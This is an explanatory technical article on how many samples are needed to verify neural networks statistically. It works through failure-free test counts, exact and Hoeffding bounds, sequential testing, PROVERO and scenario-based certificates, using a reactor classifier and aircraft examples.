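# How much data is enough to verify a neural network from samples

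## What it means to verify a neural network from data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers use neural networks in aircraft, vehicles and industrial plants, where a wrong output can hurt someone, so they want evidence that a network meets a stated requirement before they rely on it. Verification is the process of getting that evidence. In data-driven verification, an assessor runs the network, or the larger system that contains it, on a finite set of sample cases and uses the results to judge whether the requirement also holds in untested cases. The number of samples needed varies greatly with the claim the assessor wants to make, and it also depends on information that the samples don't contain.

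Suppose a chemical plant uses a network to label each sensor reading from a reactor as normal or abnormal. Abnormal readings come from conditions outside routine operation, such as a stuck valve or a runaway temperature, and make up 1 in 10,000 readings. They fall into 50 equally rare kinds, so each kind appears about once in 500,000 readings.

### Neither an accuracy score nor a proof

Developers usually test a network's accuracy by running it on labelled examples held back from training and reporting the share it gets right. If the reactor network labelled every reading normal, it would score about 99.99% on a typical set of held-back readings and miss every fault. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, point out that developers train and test networks on finite sets and then expect them to do well on inputs outside those sets. Data-driven verification has to replace that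 expectation with either a number for how likely its conclusion is to be wrong or an explicit assumption from which the conclusion follows.

Formal verification is much more demanding. A tool proves by calculation that the requirement holds for every input in a given set, so the result has no failure rate and doesn't depend on which samples were drawn. But the tools are limited. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest among them. Most of the existing benchmark problems cover only a small neighbourhood around individual data samples, or part of the range of states. The winning tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. For the worst of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14.33%. Developers had trained all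 six specifically to be certifiable, so ordinary networks may well do worse. The tools also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen entrants gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample, and one benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch tools that claim a false proof.

Sampling can sometimes help when formal verification fails to reach a conclusion. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes an approach that uses samples to estimate the ranges of values inside the network, then feeds those ranges into a formal method. On contest problems that the leading formal tools had left unresolved, it gave safety information with a stated level of confidence, though not a proof.

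### What a claim has to state

The property is the precise requirement, for instance that the label matches the reactor's true state, or that an output error never exceeds 2%. Any case where the property does not hold is a failure. The failure probability, p, is the chance that one case drawn from a stated distribution is a failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) expresses it as an integral, which in its simplest form is

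p = ∫ 1[x is a failure] · π(x) dx

where π(x) is the probability density of the input x, and the bracket counts 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A value of exactly zero corresponds to a network that formal verification could pass. Any other value measures how far short the network falls.

For most purposes, the distribution that matters is the operating distribution, meaning how often each input or state occurs in actual use. This distribution is often unknown. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) acknowledges that proving a probabilistic claim requires a known input distribution, and suggests using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown. The resulting claim is sound for the standard distribution but may be a poor description of the system in actual use.

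The assessor then chooses a tolerance, ε, which is the largest failure probability the claim allows, and an error risk, δ, which is the largest accepted chance that the sampling procedure supports a false claim. Confidence is 1 − δ. The usual calculations also assume independent samples, where the outcome of one draw gives no information about the next, so ten thousand readings from one quiet afternoon do not qualify.

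Suppose the reactor network labels 1,000 independent readings correctly. Whether that is enough depends on ε and δ. If p were 1%, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004, so the data are strong evidence that p is below 1%. If p were 0.1%, the same result would occur 37% of the time, and if p were 0.01%, 90% of the time. The data are therefore weak evidence that p is below 0.1% and almost no evidence that it is below 0.01%. Whether a 37% chance of being misled is acceptable depends on δ. Nobody should accept it for a reactor, though someone sorting through early prototypes might.

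A larger sample cannot make up for a badly chosen property or distribution. The broken network that labels everything normal has p = 0.01% over all readings, which is within a tolerance of 0.1%, and more readings would only confirm that it meets the tolerance. If the distribution is restricted to abnormal readings, the same network has p = 1.

### Three kinds of work under one name

The most direct kind of verification from data takes a finished network, draws random inputs and estimates how often the output breaks the property. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the output lands inside a safe set with at least a chosen probability. For one small network, with both that probability and the confidence set at 99.9%, one of its sampling methods needs 12,510 samples and finds only a boundary that the output rarely crosses. The other needs 3,800,452 samples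 and estimates the full distribution of the output's distance from the edge of the safe set, accurate to 0.001 throughout. The number of samples needed can therefore differ three-hundredfold for the same network, safe set and confidence, depending on how much the assessor wants to know.

Methods of this kind often need only the ability to run the network. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) needs only this and independent samples to decide whether a property holds for less than a given fraction of inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then compute a guaranteed range for the probability of safety. A search for failures succeeds once it finds one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation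 of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes this search from estimating the failure probability, which it calls important for acceptance and certification.

Control engineers have a harder problem, because they often want to verify a whole machine or process whose equations of motion nobody knows. They work instead from recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states over time. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. Some methods fit a model to the recordings and verify the model, which may differ from the machine. Others use the data to construct a certificate directly. A certificate is a mathematical object whose conditions imply the property. A barrier certificate, for example, is a function of the state whose value is below a chosen level at every starting state and above it at every unsafe state. If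 the function's value never rises along any trajectory, no trajectory can get from a starting state to an unsafe one. If no such function is found, the system could still be either safe or unsafe.

Those conditions have to hold at every state, but the recordings contain only some states. Samari and colleagues therefore sort the methods by what they add to the data. Some add random sampling and accept a conclusion that holds only with a certain probability. Others add a limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next, or some known structure in the equations. The random-sampling methods typically need each sample to come from its own independent trajectory, which is slow, costly and disruptive on real equipment, so they suit simulators best.

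Data can also determine which inputs a formal proof covers. Gopinath and colleagues start from inputs with known labels and group them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, splitting groups until each contains only one label. Around the centre of each group they draw a ball whose radius is the members' average distance from the centre. A formal tool then either proves that the network gives no point in the ball a particular wrong label or finds a counterexample. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, use "data-driven verification" to mean this method in particular, though the phrase can have other meanings. The proof covers every point in the ball, but the belief that all those points should have the same label is still a guess from the data, which Gopinath and colleagues call a hypothesis.

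### Right at every sample and wrong in between

If networks were linear, most of the difficulty would disappear. Let f be a linear function of d inputs, measured without noise at d linearly independent input vectors x₁, …, x_d, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Every other input is then some weighted sum c₁x₁ + … + c_dx_d, and its output must be c₁f(x₁) + … + c_df(x_d), so the d samples determine f everywhere. With d = 2, for example, if f(1, 0) = 3 and f(0, 1) = 5, then f(2, −1) = 1. A constant offset requires one more sample. Some of the structural methods in the survey by Samari and colleagues use a similar idea. If the data from a single run satisfy a rank condition, they contain enough information about the system to support a guarantee.

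Neural networks are not linear. Many use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces joined at kinks, so samples from one piece don't determine the function on the next.

The smallest case has one input, x, between 0 and 1. Say the correct output is 0 everywhere and the property is that the output stays below some height h. The network outputs 0 except on a short stretch of width w, where the output climbs in a straight line to h and comes straight back down. It gains a height h over a distance w/2, so the slope is 2h/w. Three ReLU units are enough to build this bump:

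b(x) = (2h/w) · [r(x − a) − 2r(x − a − w/2) + r(x − a − w)]

where r is the ReLU and a is the point where the bump begins.

Any n sample points the assessor picks divide the interval into n + 1 gaps, and at least one gap must be at least 1/(n + 1) wide. A network with the bump in that gap outputs 0 at all n points, exactly as a perfect network would, but violates the property. Even a million samples leave room for a bump about a millionth wide, and no finite number of samples can rule out every bump.

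It is fair to place the bump after seeing the samples, even though a real network is finished before anyone tests it, because the assessor does not know where the bump is. The data are the same with or without it, so no analysis can separate the two cases. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, call this kind of construction a fooling function. It is zero at every sample, so no method that uses those samples can tell it from its negative.

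The bump argument does not apply to every network. *New lower bounds for the integration of periodic functions* (2023) describes bumps as probably the most widely used way to prove such limits, but notes that they are unavailable among analytic functions, which cannot be zero along a whole stretch without being zero everywhere. Networks built from smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent are analytic. This exception does little to help verification, because an analytic function can still be zero at any finite list of points and large in between.

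A limit on the slope can rule the bump out. Fitting a bump of height 1 between a thousand evenly spread samples takes a slope of about 2,000. If the assessor knows that the slope never exceeds some limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, then a bump of height h must be at least 2h/L wide, which is too wide to fit between closely spaced samples. For example, if L = 10 and there are six samples at 1/12, 3/12 and so on up to 11/12, no point is further than 1/12 from a sample. An output that is zero at all six samples therefore cannot exceed 10/12, so a bump of height 1 is impossible. L has to come from a source other than the samples, such as an analysis of the network's weights or the physics of the plant, because the bumpy network's samples are all zero and so is any slope computed from them.

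Random sampling does not require L, but it supports a weaker claim. If inputs are distributed uniformly over the interval, 1,000 independent draws miss a bump that covers a thousandth of it 37% of the time, and almost never miss one that covers a hundredth. The draws therefore limit how much of the interval bumps can occupy, but do not rule them out entirely.

Failures this rare exist in real designs. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype replaced its large lookup table with 45 neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to the starting positions that lead to them. Usually within a minute, they found encounters that end in a near mid-air collision, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line. They also ran random simulations,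 spread uniformly over the operating conditions, in batches of 1.5 million. For encounters where the two aircraft start at different heights and converge, each batch found 0.07 unsafe cases on average. That is about seven cases over the hundred batches they ran, so at least 93 batches found none. In the unsafe cases the simulations found, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found an unsafe case at 964.

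Bak and Tran got a proof for part of the speed range, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They rounded the state of the two aircraft to a finite set of values before it reached the networks, so the networks could receive only those values. The proof holds only for the rounded system.

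## How many tests one fixed claim needs

Putting an upper limit on how often the reactor network fails takes the fewest random tests when the network passes all of them.

### When every test passes

Suppose the plant wants to claim that the network mislabels at most 1 reading in 10,000, so ε = 0.0001, and it accepts an error risk of δ = 0.05. The assessor draws n independent readings from the operating distribution and accepts the claim only if the network labels all of them correctly. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A network that breaks the claim has p above ε, which makes its chance of getting through less than (1 − ε)^n. The assessor needs that chance to be no larger than δ:

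(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln δ. Dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For the reactor network this comes to 29,956 tests.

When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so 95% confidence requires about 3/ε tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually apply it in reverse, to conclude after n tests without a failure that p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9999% it becomes 13.8. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence therefore takes less than five times as many tests, whereas cutting the tolerance by a factor of ten takes ten times as many at any confidence level. The number of tests doesn't depend on how many sensors feed the network.

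The 5% means that if an assessor ran this test on a large batch of networks that all break the claim, at most about 5% of them would pass. A network that has passed doesn't necessarily have a 5% chance of being bad, because that chance also depends on what share of the tested networks are bad.

The broken network that labels everything normal has an error rate right at this tolerance, so it passes one time in twenty, when the sample happens to contain no abnormal readings. A sample of 29,956 readings contains only about three abnormal ones on average, so even a good network that passes has had its fault detection tested on roughly three faults.

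Networks that satisfy the claim also often fail this test. A network with p = 0.00005, half the tolerance, passes only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a network needs a failure probability of about 1 in 584,000, which is far below the tolerance.

### When some tests fail

An assessor can allow for a few failures by planning a larger sample. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n tests is

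P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. The upper confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance equals δ. Any larger p would make a result this good even less likely. This is the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" method, and with k = 0 it reduces to the failure-free formula. For the reactor claim, a plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 tests. Allowing two takes about 63,000, and allowing ten takes about 170,000.

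The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, is useless when no test fails. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and implies certainty after any number of tests. *AgentAssay* (2026), which gives pass or fail verdicts on AI agents, uses the exact interval for its formal guarantee and an approximation called the Wilson interval in practice, on the grounds that the coverage is similar. The coverage does differ for very rare failures. A one-sided 95% Wilson limit drops to 0.0001 after about 27,050 failure-free tests, but a network with exactly that failure rate would pass them all 6.7% of the time, more than the intended 5%. Two-sided intervals split δ between an upper and a lower limit, so an assessor who uses an exact two-sided 95% interval to check only the upper limit needs about 36,900 failure-free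 tests instead of 29,956.

Many papers use a general formula instead, and the numbers become enormous. Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed failure rate falls short of p by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²), whatever p is. Setting t = ε and the probability to δ gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

which for the reactor network is about 150 million tests, 5,000 times the failure-free count.

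The difference arises because Hoeffding's formula has to hold whatever p is. The observed rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half, and p(1 − p) is 2,500 times smaller at p = 0.0001 than it is there. The 150 million tests would also measure a failure rate of 30% to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Assessing a reactor doesn't require that precision, because a few dozen readings are enough to rule out a network that fails 30% of the time.

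Several formulas are called the "Chernoff bound", and they can differ just as much. Some have the same ε² as Hoeffding's. The version in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* limits the chance that the observed rate falls short of the true rate p by η to e^(−nη²/2p), which is tighter when p is small. With both p and η set to ε, this becomes e^(−nε/2), and the reactor claim needs about 60,000 failure-free tests, only twice the exact count.

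### Aircraft fuel gauges

*Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2004), a patent application from an aircraft equipment maker, proposed the failure-free count for networks used in aircraft, such as those that gauge fuel. The existing method evaluated a network at every point of an evenly spaced grid. With 21 values per input, a network with five inputs needs 4.08 million evaluations, one with ten needs 1.67 × 10¹³, and one with twenty needs 2.78 × 10²⁶. At an assumed 20 million evaluations a second, the ten-input grid takes just under ten days and the twenty-input grid over 400 billion years. Random sampling avoids this growth because the number of samples it needs does not depend on how many inputs the network has.

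The application gives one table for a general Chernoff bound, which has the same form as Hoeffding's formula, and another for failure-free tests. Recomputing both shows that four entries in the general table are wrong. In the column for δ = 10⁻⁸, every row after the first repeats the figure from the column to its left.

| Tolerance ε | Error risk δ | General bound, recomputed | General bound, as printed | Failure-free count |
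|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 6.91 × 10¹² | 6.91 × 10¹² | 1.38 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 × 10¹⁴ | 8.06 × 10¹⁴ | 1.84 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 × 10¹⁸ | 8.06 × 10¹⁸ | 1.84 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.15 × 10¹⁹ | 1.15 × 10¹⁹ | 2.30 × 10¹⁰ |

The misprints make the general bound about an eighth too low, a small error compared with the gap between the two methods. At 20 million evaluations a second, the 2.30 × 10¹⁰ tests in the bottom row take about 19 minutes, while the tests the general bound requires for the same claim would take about 18,000 years.

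Testing can still take too much computation if the requirement covers a longer period than one run of the network. Aviation requirements are often stated per flight hour. Zakrzewski considers a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a network that runs ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. That allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ per run (the document mistakenly gives 2.78 × 10⁻¹³). With δ = 10⁻⁹, the test then needs about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ runs without a failure, which would take some 14 months on the same processor. Zakrzewski suggests that the rest of the system might filter out isolated errors, so that only three bad outputs in a row would matter. If outputs failed independently, a failure probability of about 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ per run would then be enough (the document's figure of 6.52 × 10⁻⁵ results from the earlier error). But Zakrzewski acknowledges that successive inputs resemble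 each other, so one bad output makes the next more likely.

The count also assumes that the assessor can draw inputs from the right distribution. Zakrzewski draws them uniformly from the permitted range by default, but recommends matching the actual frequencies when engineers know them, since aircraft enter some operating regimes much less often than others. When a network helps control the system that produces its inputs, the assessor may have to simulate the two together to find out which inputs occur.

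Each test also needs a trusted answer to compare against. The networks in the patent application replace a known function, which a computer can evaluate for any input. But that function is a model of the aircraft, and no number of tests against it will show where the model is wrong. Trusted answers are harder to get for the reactor network, because someone has to establish whether each reading really was normal. At two minutes per reading, an engineer would take about 1,000 hours to label 29,956 readings.

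### Stopping when the result looks good

All these counts assume that the assessor fixed the sample size and the number of permitted failures beforehand. Suppose one test fails during the planned 29,956. The assessor sees that 47,400 tests with one failure allowed would also have been enough, so he or she extends the run to that number and accepts the network if nothing else fails. Each plan is sound by itself, but using both raises the chance that a network right at the tolerance will pass from 5% to 7.6%. Another extension, to 63,000 tests with two failures allowed, raises it to 9.4%. If there is no limit on extensions, the network will eventually pass, because random fluctuations will make its record look good enough.

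Sequential tests let the assessor look at the results as they arrive and still keep the error risk under control. The classic one is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe it as a way to check systems by simulation, and *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) sets out the version with a running score. The assessor picks an acceptable failure probability p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁, and starts the score at zero. Each failure adds ln(p₁/p₀) to it. Each pass adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), a very small negative number. If α is the accepted risk of rejecting a network at p₀ and β the accepted risk of approving one at p₁, then:

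- testing stops with a rejection when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α);
- testing stops with an approval when it drops to ln(β/(1 − α)).

For the reactor network, take p₀ = 0.00005, p₁ = 0.0001 and both risks at 5%. The boundaries are at plus and minus 2.94. Each failure adds 0.69, which takes about 13,900 passes to cancel. If nothing fails, the network is approved after about 58,900 tests. A fixed plan for the same values and risks needs about 314,000 tests and allows up to 22 failures. The sequential test averages about 173,000 tests when p equals p₀ and 137,000 when p equals p₁, by Wald's approximation.

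Wald's boundaries are also approximate. In Legay and Delahaye's example, with target risks of 20% and 10%, the theory guarantees only that the actual risks are at most 22.2% and 12.5%, though they were 17.5% and 8.2% in 10,000 simulated repetitions. If the true probability lies between p₀ and p₁, in the indifference region, the test can end either way without breaking its guarantee.

Other methods, called anytime-valid, give a confidence limit that holds at every sample size at once. One simple version keeps a running product that starts at 1. Suppose the assessor suspects that the reactor network's true failure probability is about 0.00002. Each pass multiplies the product by (1 − 0.00002)/(1 − 0.0001), just over 1.00008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.00002/0.0001, or 0.2. If p were 0.0001 or higher, the product would average at most 1 after any number of tests, so by Ville's inequality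 the chance of it ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. The assessor can check after every reading and accept the claim as soon as the product reaches 20, which takes about 37,400 tests with no failures, 57,600 with one and 77,700 with two. The fixed plans needed 29,956, 47,400 and 63,000, so the option to keep testing requires roughly a quarter more tests here. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an anytime-valid interval to decide when to stop sampling a language model's answers to a prompt.

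### PROVERO and its successor

PROVERO, the tool presented in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, applies early stopping to neural networks by trying easy questions before hard ones. The user sets a threshold θ and a margin η. PROVERO's basic step takes two values θ₁ < θ₂, draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

samples, and compares the observed rate with a cutoff between them. A wide gap between θ₁ and θ₂ makes N small. PROVERO therefore begins with the widest gaps, from 0 to θ on one side and from θ + η to 1 on the other. If the lower test shows that p is small, it returns "Yes", and if the upper test shows that p is large, it returns "No". Otherwise it halves both gaps and tries again, until all that remains is the narrow gap from θ to θ + η. To keep the total error risk at δ, it divides δ equally among the largest number of tests it could end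 up running.

PROVERO's developers tested it on 38 image classifiers with between about 3,000 and 50 million internal units, checking what share of slightly altered copies of an image changed the network's label. ERAN, a formal tool, timed out on the five largest networks. On the smaller ones, it reached no conclusion for more than half of the images once the alterations exceeded a modest size. PROVERO reached a conclusion in more than 95% of cases on the smaller networks and more than 98% on the larger ones. PROVERO had the easier task, since ERAN is designed to prove that no altered copy changes the label.

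PROVERO's reported reductions in sample count, by factors of 27, 74 and 687, are inflated because the baseline uses 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples, six times what Hoeffding's inequality requires for the same job. Against Hoeffding, the factors would be about 4.5, 12 and 115. The largest reduction comes from runs with θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, which averaged 80,424 samples. A "Yes" in these runs rules out only values of p above θ + η = 0.0011, eleven times the nominal threshold θ. By the exact binomial calculation, a fixed sample of about 10,500 with up to four failures allowed would separate 0.0001 from 0.0011 at the same 99% confidence.

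*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PROVERO's series of tests with one. It checks how often a network gives a different label after a compiler converts it into a faster form for particular hardware. The tool computes upper and lower limits for p as samples arrive. It accepts when the upper limit drops to θ, rejects when the lower limit rises above θ + η, and gives no verdict if neither happens before a preset cap. The limits can be anytime-valid or exact binomial. For exact binomial limits, the tool divides δ by the number of planned looks, so that the total chance of an error across all looks is at most δ.

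In searches for the largest alteration a network tolerates, the anytime-valid version used between 83,000 and 130,000 samples on average, while PROVERO used between 349,000 and 509,000. Its "Yes" was also stricter, meaning that p is no more than θ itself. But each search in these experiments tested up to 32 sizes of alteration, each with 99% confidence, so the confidence that every verdict in a search was right could be as low as 68%. Li and colleagues found that dividing the error risk across the tests in a search restored 99% confidence but required about one and a half times as many samples.

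### Testing again after a repair

When a safety-critical system fails a test, engineers repair the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, examine how long the second test should be. Their example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. Allowing one failure would raise the number to 6,636, but the regulator would not accept software with a known fault, however good its record.

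One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This is less strict than it sounds, because it ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes. If engineers kept repeating the test without repairing anything, even bad software would eventually pass.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep a running total that includes the failures. They start by assuming that every value of p is equally likely, which gives counts exactly one lower than the standard method. The table shows the total number of demands the software must face to pass under three versions of the requirement.

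| Failures so far | 99% sure that p is below 0.001 | 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands | 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |

If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, meeting the requirement on p takes another 5,635 demands without failure, more than the original test. If it comes on the last demand, meeting the requirement takes only 2,033 more, because the long run of earlier successes still counts. Littlewood and Wright prefer requirements about future performance, under which the next test is always longer than the one before. Even after a failure on the last demand, meeting the requirement for the next 46 demands takes 4,627 more.

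If the assessor runs the tests in batches, such as all the pipe breaks together, as the reactor's testers did, the first failure is not the first in a random order. The assessor therefore has to finish the whole planned sample before working out how many tests the next one should have.

These rules are cautious in giving no credit for the repair, but they also assume that the repair does not make the software worse. Littlewood and Wright admit that a bad repair could raise p by any amount. The assumption is harder to defend for a neural network, because repairing one often means retraining it, which can change its output for any input. If the reactor network failed once, at the 5,000th reading, the rule based on p would require about 42,400 more readings. An assessor who doesn't trust the earlier passes after retraining could still count the failure against the network and require about 47,400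 fresh readings. These must be new because the developers may have used the old ones to make the repair.

### The count depends on the unknown answer

A failure-free test has a definite size because the calculation leaves out how many good networks the test will reject. If the plant also wants a good network to have a fair chance of passing, the sample size depends on how good the network is. The table gives approximate sizes for fixed plans with a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, a 5% chance of accepting a network whose failure probability equals ε, and a 95% chance of accepting one with the failure probability shown.

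| True failure probability | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 63,000 |
| 0.00005 | 314,000 |
| 0.00009 | 10 million |
| 0.000099 | 1.1 billion |

When the true rate p is close to the tolerance ε, the number of tests needed grows roughly as ε/(ε − p)². Halving the gap between p and ε quadruples the number of tests, because the random error in the observed rate shrinks only with the square root of that number.

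PROVERO also needs more samples when the true rate is close to the threshold. With θ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, it needs 4,246 samples to reject a network whose true rate is 0.3, but if the true rate is close to 0.1, its final test alone needs more than 7 million. Li and colleagues saw the same effect on a single network with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. With large alterations, their tool accepted 1 image out of 50 and used about 2 million samples per image. When they halved the size of the alterations, it accepted all 50 and used about 130,000 samples per image.

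To choose the sample size in advance, the assessor would therefore need to know p, the quantity being tested. A small pilot sample can show that p is far from ε, but if p is close, the pilot would have to be about as large as the full test to measure the gap accurately. Sequential testing removes the need to guess p, but the assessor learns how many tests are needed only as testing goes on, and has to decide how many to run before giving up without an answer.

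## Certifying a whole region of states from samples

The sample counts so far apply to a claim that the assessor writes down before drawing any samples. Someone who constructs a certificate from data instead adjusts it until it agrees with every sample, so that agreement is partly a result of the adjustment. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can agree with any finite set of samples, including samples from an unsafe system. A fitted certificate therefore needs more data than a fixed claim, and the extra amount depends on how much freedom the fit had.

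### Fitting a certificate to the data

The scenario approach supplies a count when the fitting problem is convex, which means roughly that any blend of two acceptable fits is also acceptable. Suppose an engineer wants a barrier certificate for a reactor with two state variables, temperature and pressure, and nobody knows the reactor's equations. In the version that Samari and colleagues describe, the engineer takes these steps:

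1. Choose a formula for the certificate with adjustable weights. A polynomial with powers up to the square of each variable has nine.
2. Draw N states independently, run the system for one step from each, and record the next state.
3. Write out the certificate's conditions at each sampled state, using the recorded next state in place of the unknown equations.
4. Find the weights that make the worst violation among the samples, μ, as small as possible.
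5. Accept the certificate if μ is zero or negative.

The nine weights and μ make ten fitted quantities, so d = 10. With confidence 1 − δ, the certificate's conditions then fail at a new random state with probability at most ε, as long as

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

With ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, N is 4,764. Raising the confidence by reducing δ to 10⁻¹⁰ adds only about 1,840 samples.

The guarantee works because at most d samples determine the solution of a convex problem with d fitted quantities. Removing any other sample leaves the solution unchanged, so the rest act much like fresh tests. The formula above simplifies an exact condition, which is the binomial formula for a fixed claim with d − 1 permitted failures. Each fitted quantity after the first therefore requires as many extra samples as one more permitted failure. For the two-variable certificate, the exact condition gives about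 3,260 samples instead of 4,764. For a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, a certificate with eleven fitted quantities needs about 170,000 samples, the same as a fixed claim with ten permitted failures.

The number of state variables doesn't appear in either formula, but it usually affects d. A polynomial that raises each variable to at most the second power has 243 weights for five state variables and 59,049 for ten. At the same ε and δ, the simplified formula gives about 51,600 samples for five variables and 11.8 million for ten.

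The engineer can avoid this growth by fitting the certificate to one set of samples and testing it on a fresh set. Because the certificate doesn't depend on the fresh samples, 1,375 of them without a failure are enough at this tolerance and confidence, however many weights the certificate has. However, the certificate may fail this test, and probably will if the engineer fitted it to too few samples.

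Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use fresh samples to enlarge the region in which a drone relies on its learned controller. Their procedure simulates flights from random states inside a ball, shrinks the ball to exclude any states that fail, and repeats with a new batch from the smaller ball until a batch has no failures. They treat only the final batch as verification and leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. The whole procedure needs its own guarantee because each batch is another chance for an unsafe ball to pass. Dividing δ by the largest permitted number of batches would provide one. For ten batches, this adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the bracket in the simplified formula, which means about 460 more samples per batch at ε = 0.01.

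Published proofs sometimes get this kind of thing wrong. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, report that an earlier theorem used the same samples in two nested scenario arguments, which invalidates its guarantee. They also question several papers that take a bound for a function fixed in advance and apply it to one chosen from the data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory for guarantees that have both a confidence and a tolerance.)

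### Covering every claim in a class

Some engineers use a neural network as the certificate, which makes the fitting problem non-convex, so the scenario count doesn't apply. A more general approach is to draw enough samples that the guarantee holds for every certificate the fit could have produced. The number depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of yes-or-no rules involved, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Rules that raise the alarm above some temperature have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single reading either way, but given two readings, no such rule raises the alarm for only the cooler one. Rules that raise the alarm between two temperatures have a VC dimension of 2.

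Here each rule in the class flags the states where one possible certificate breaks its conditions. If the class has VC dimension v, the version of the bound that Wu and colleagues use is

N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + v · ln(40/ε))

With N samples, there is at most a chance δ that some certificate in the class fits them all and still fails on more than a share ε of new cases. This holds however the engineer chose the certificate. For v = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, N is 49,072, about ten times the scenario count. For v = 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, N is about 41 million. These figures depend on the complexity of the certificate, not on that of the network or machine under test.

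The table compares the counts at ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The last row comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality.

| What the samples have to support | Method | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| One claim fixed in advance | Failure-free count | 1,375 |
| A convex fit with 10 quantities | Scenario approach, exact | about 3,260 |
| A convex fit with 10 quantities | Scenario approach, simplified | 4,764 |
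| Any perfect fit from a class with VC dimension 10 | VC bound | 49,072 |
| The whole distribution of one measured quantity, to within 0.01 | DKW inequality | 72,544 |

An assessor may need fewer samples after checking whether a problem requires a fit at all. Wu and colleagues want to show that, from at least a share 1 − α₁ of the states in a safe set, a system has at least a 1 − α₂ chance of being in the set one step later. The tolerance ε in their formulas is the product α₁α₂, so a tolerance of 0.01 supports only a 90% chance at 90% of states. Raising both figures to 99% takes about a hundred times as many samples under the scenario formula. Their certificate can have all its weights equal to zero, and it then passes if every sampled next state is in the safe set. If any is outside, no choice of weights passes. The result therefore depends only on whether the system ever left the safe set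 during sampling. An assessor could have fixed the claim that the system stays in the set before sampling, and used 1,375 samples.

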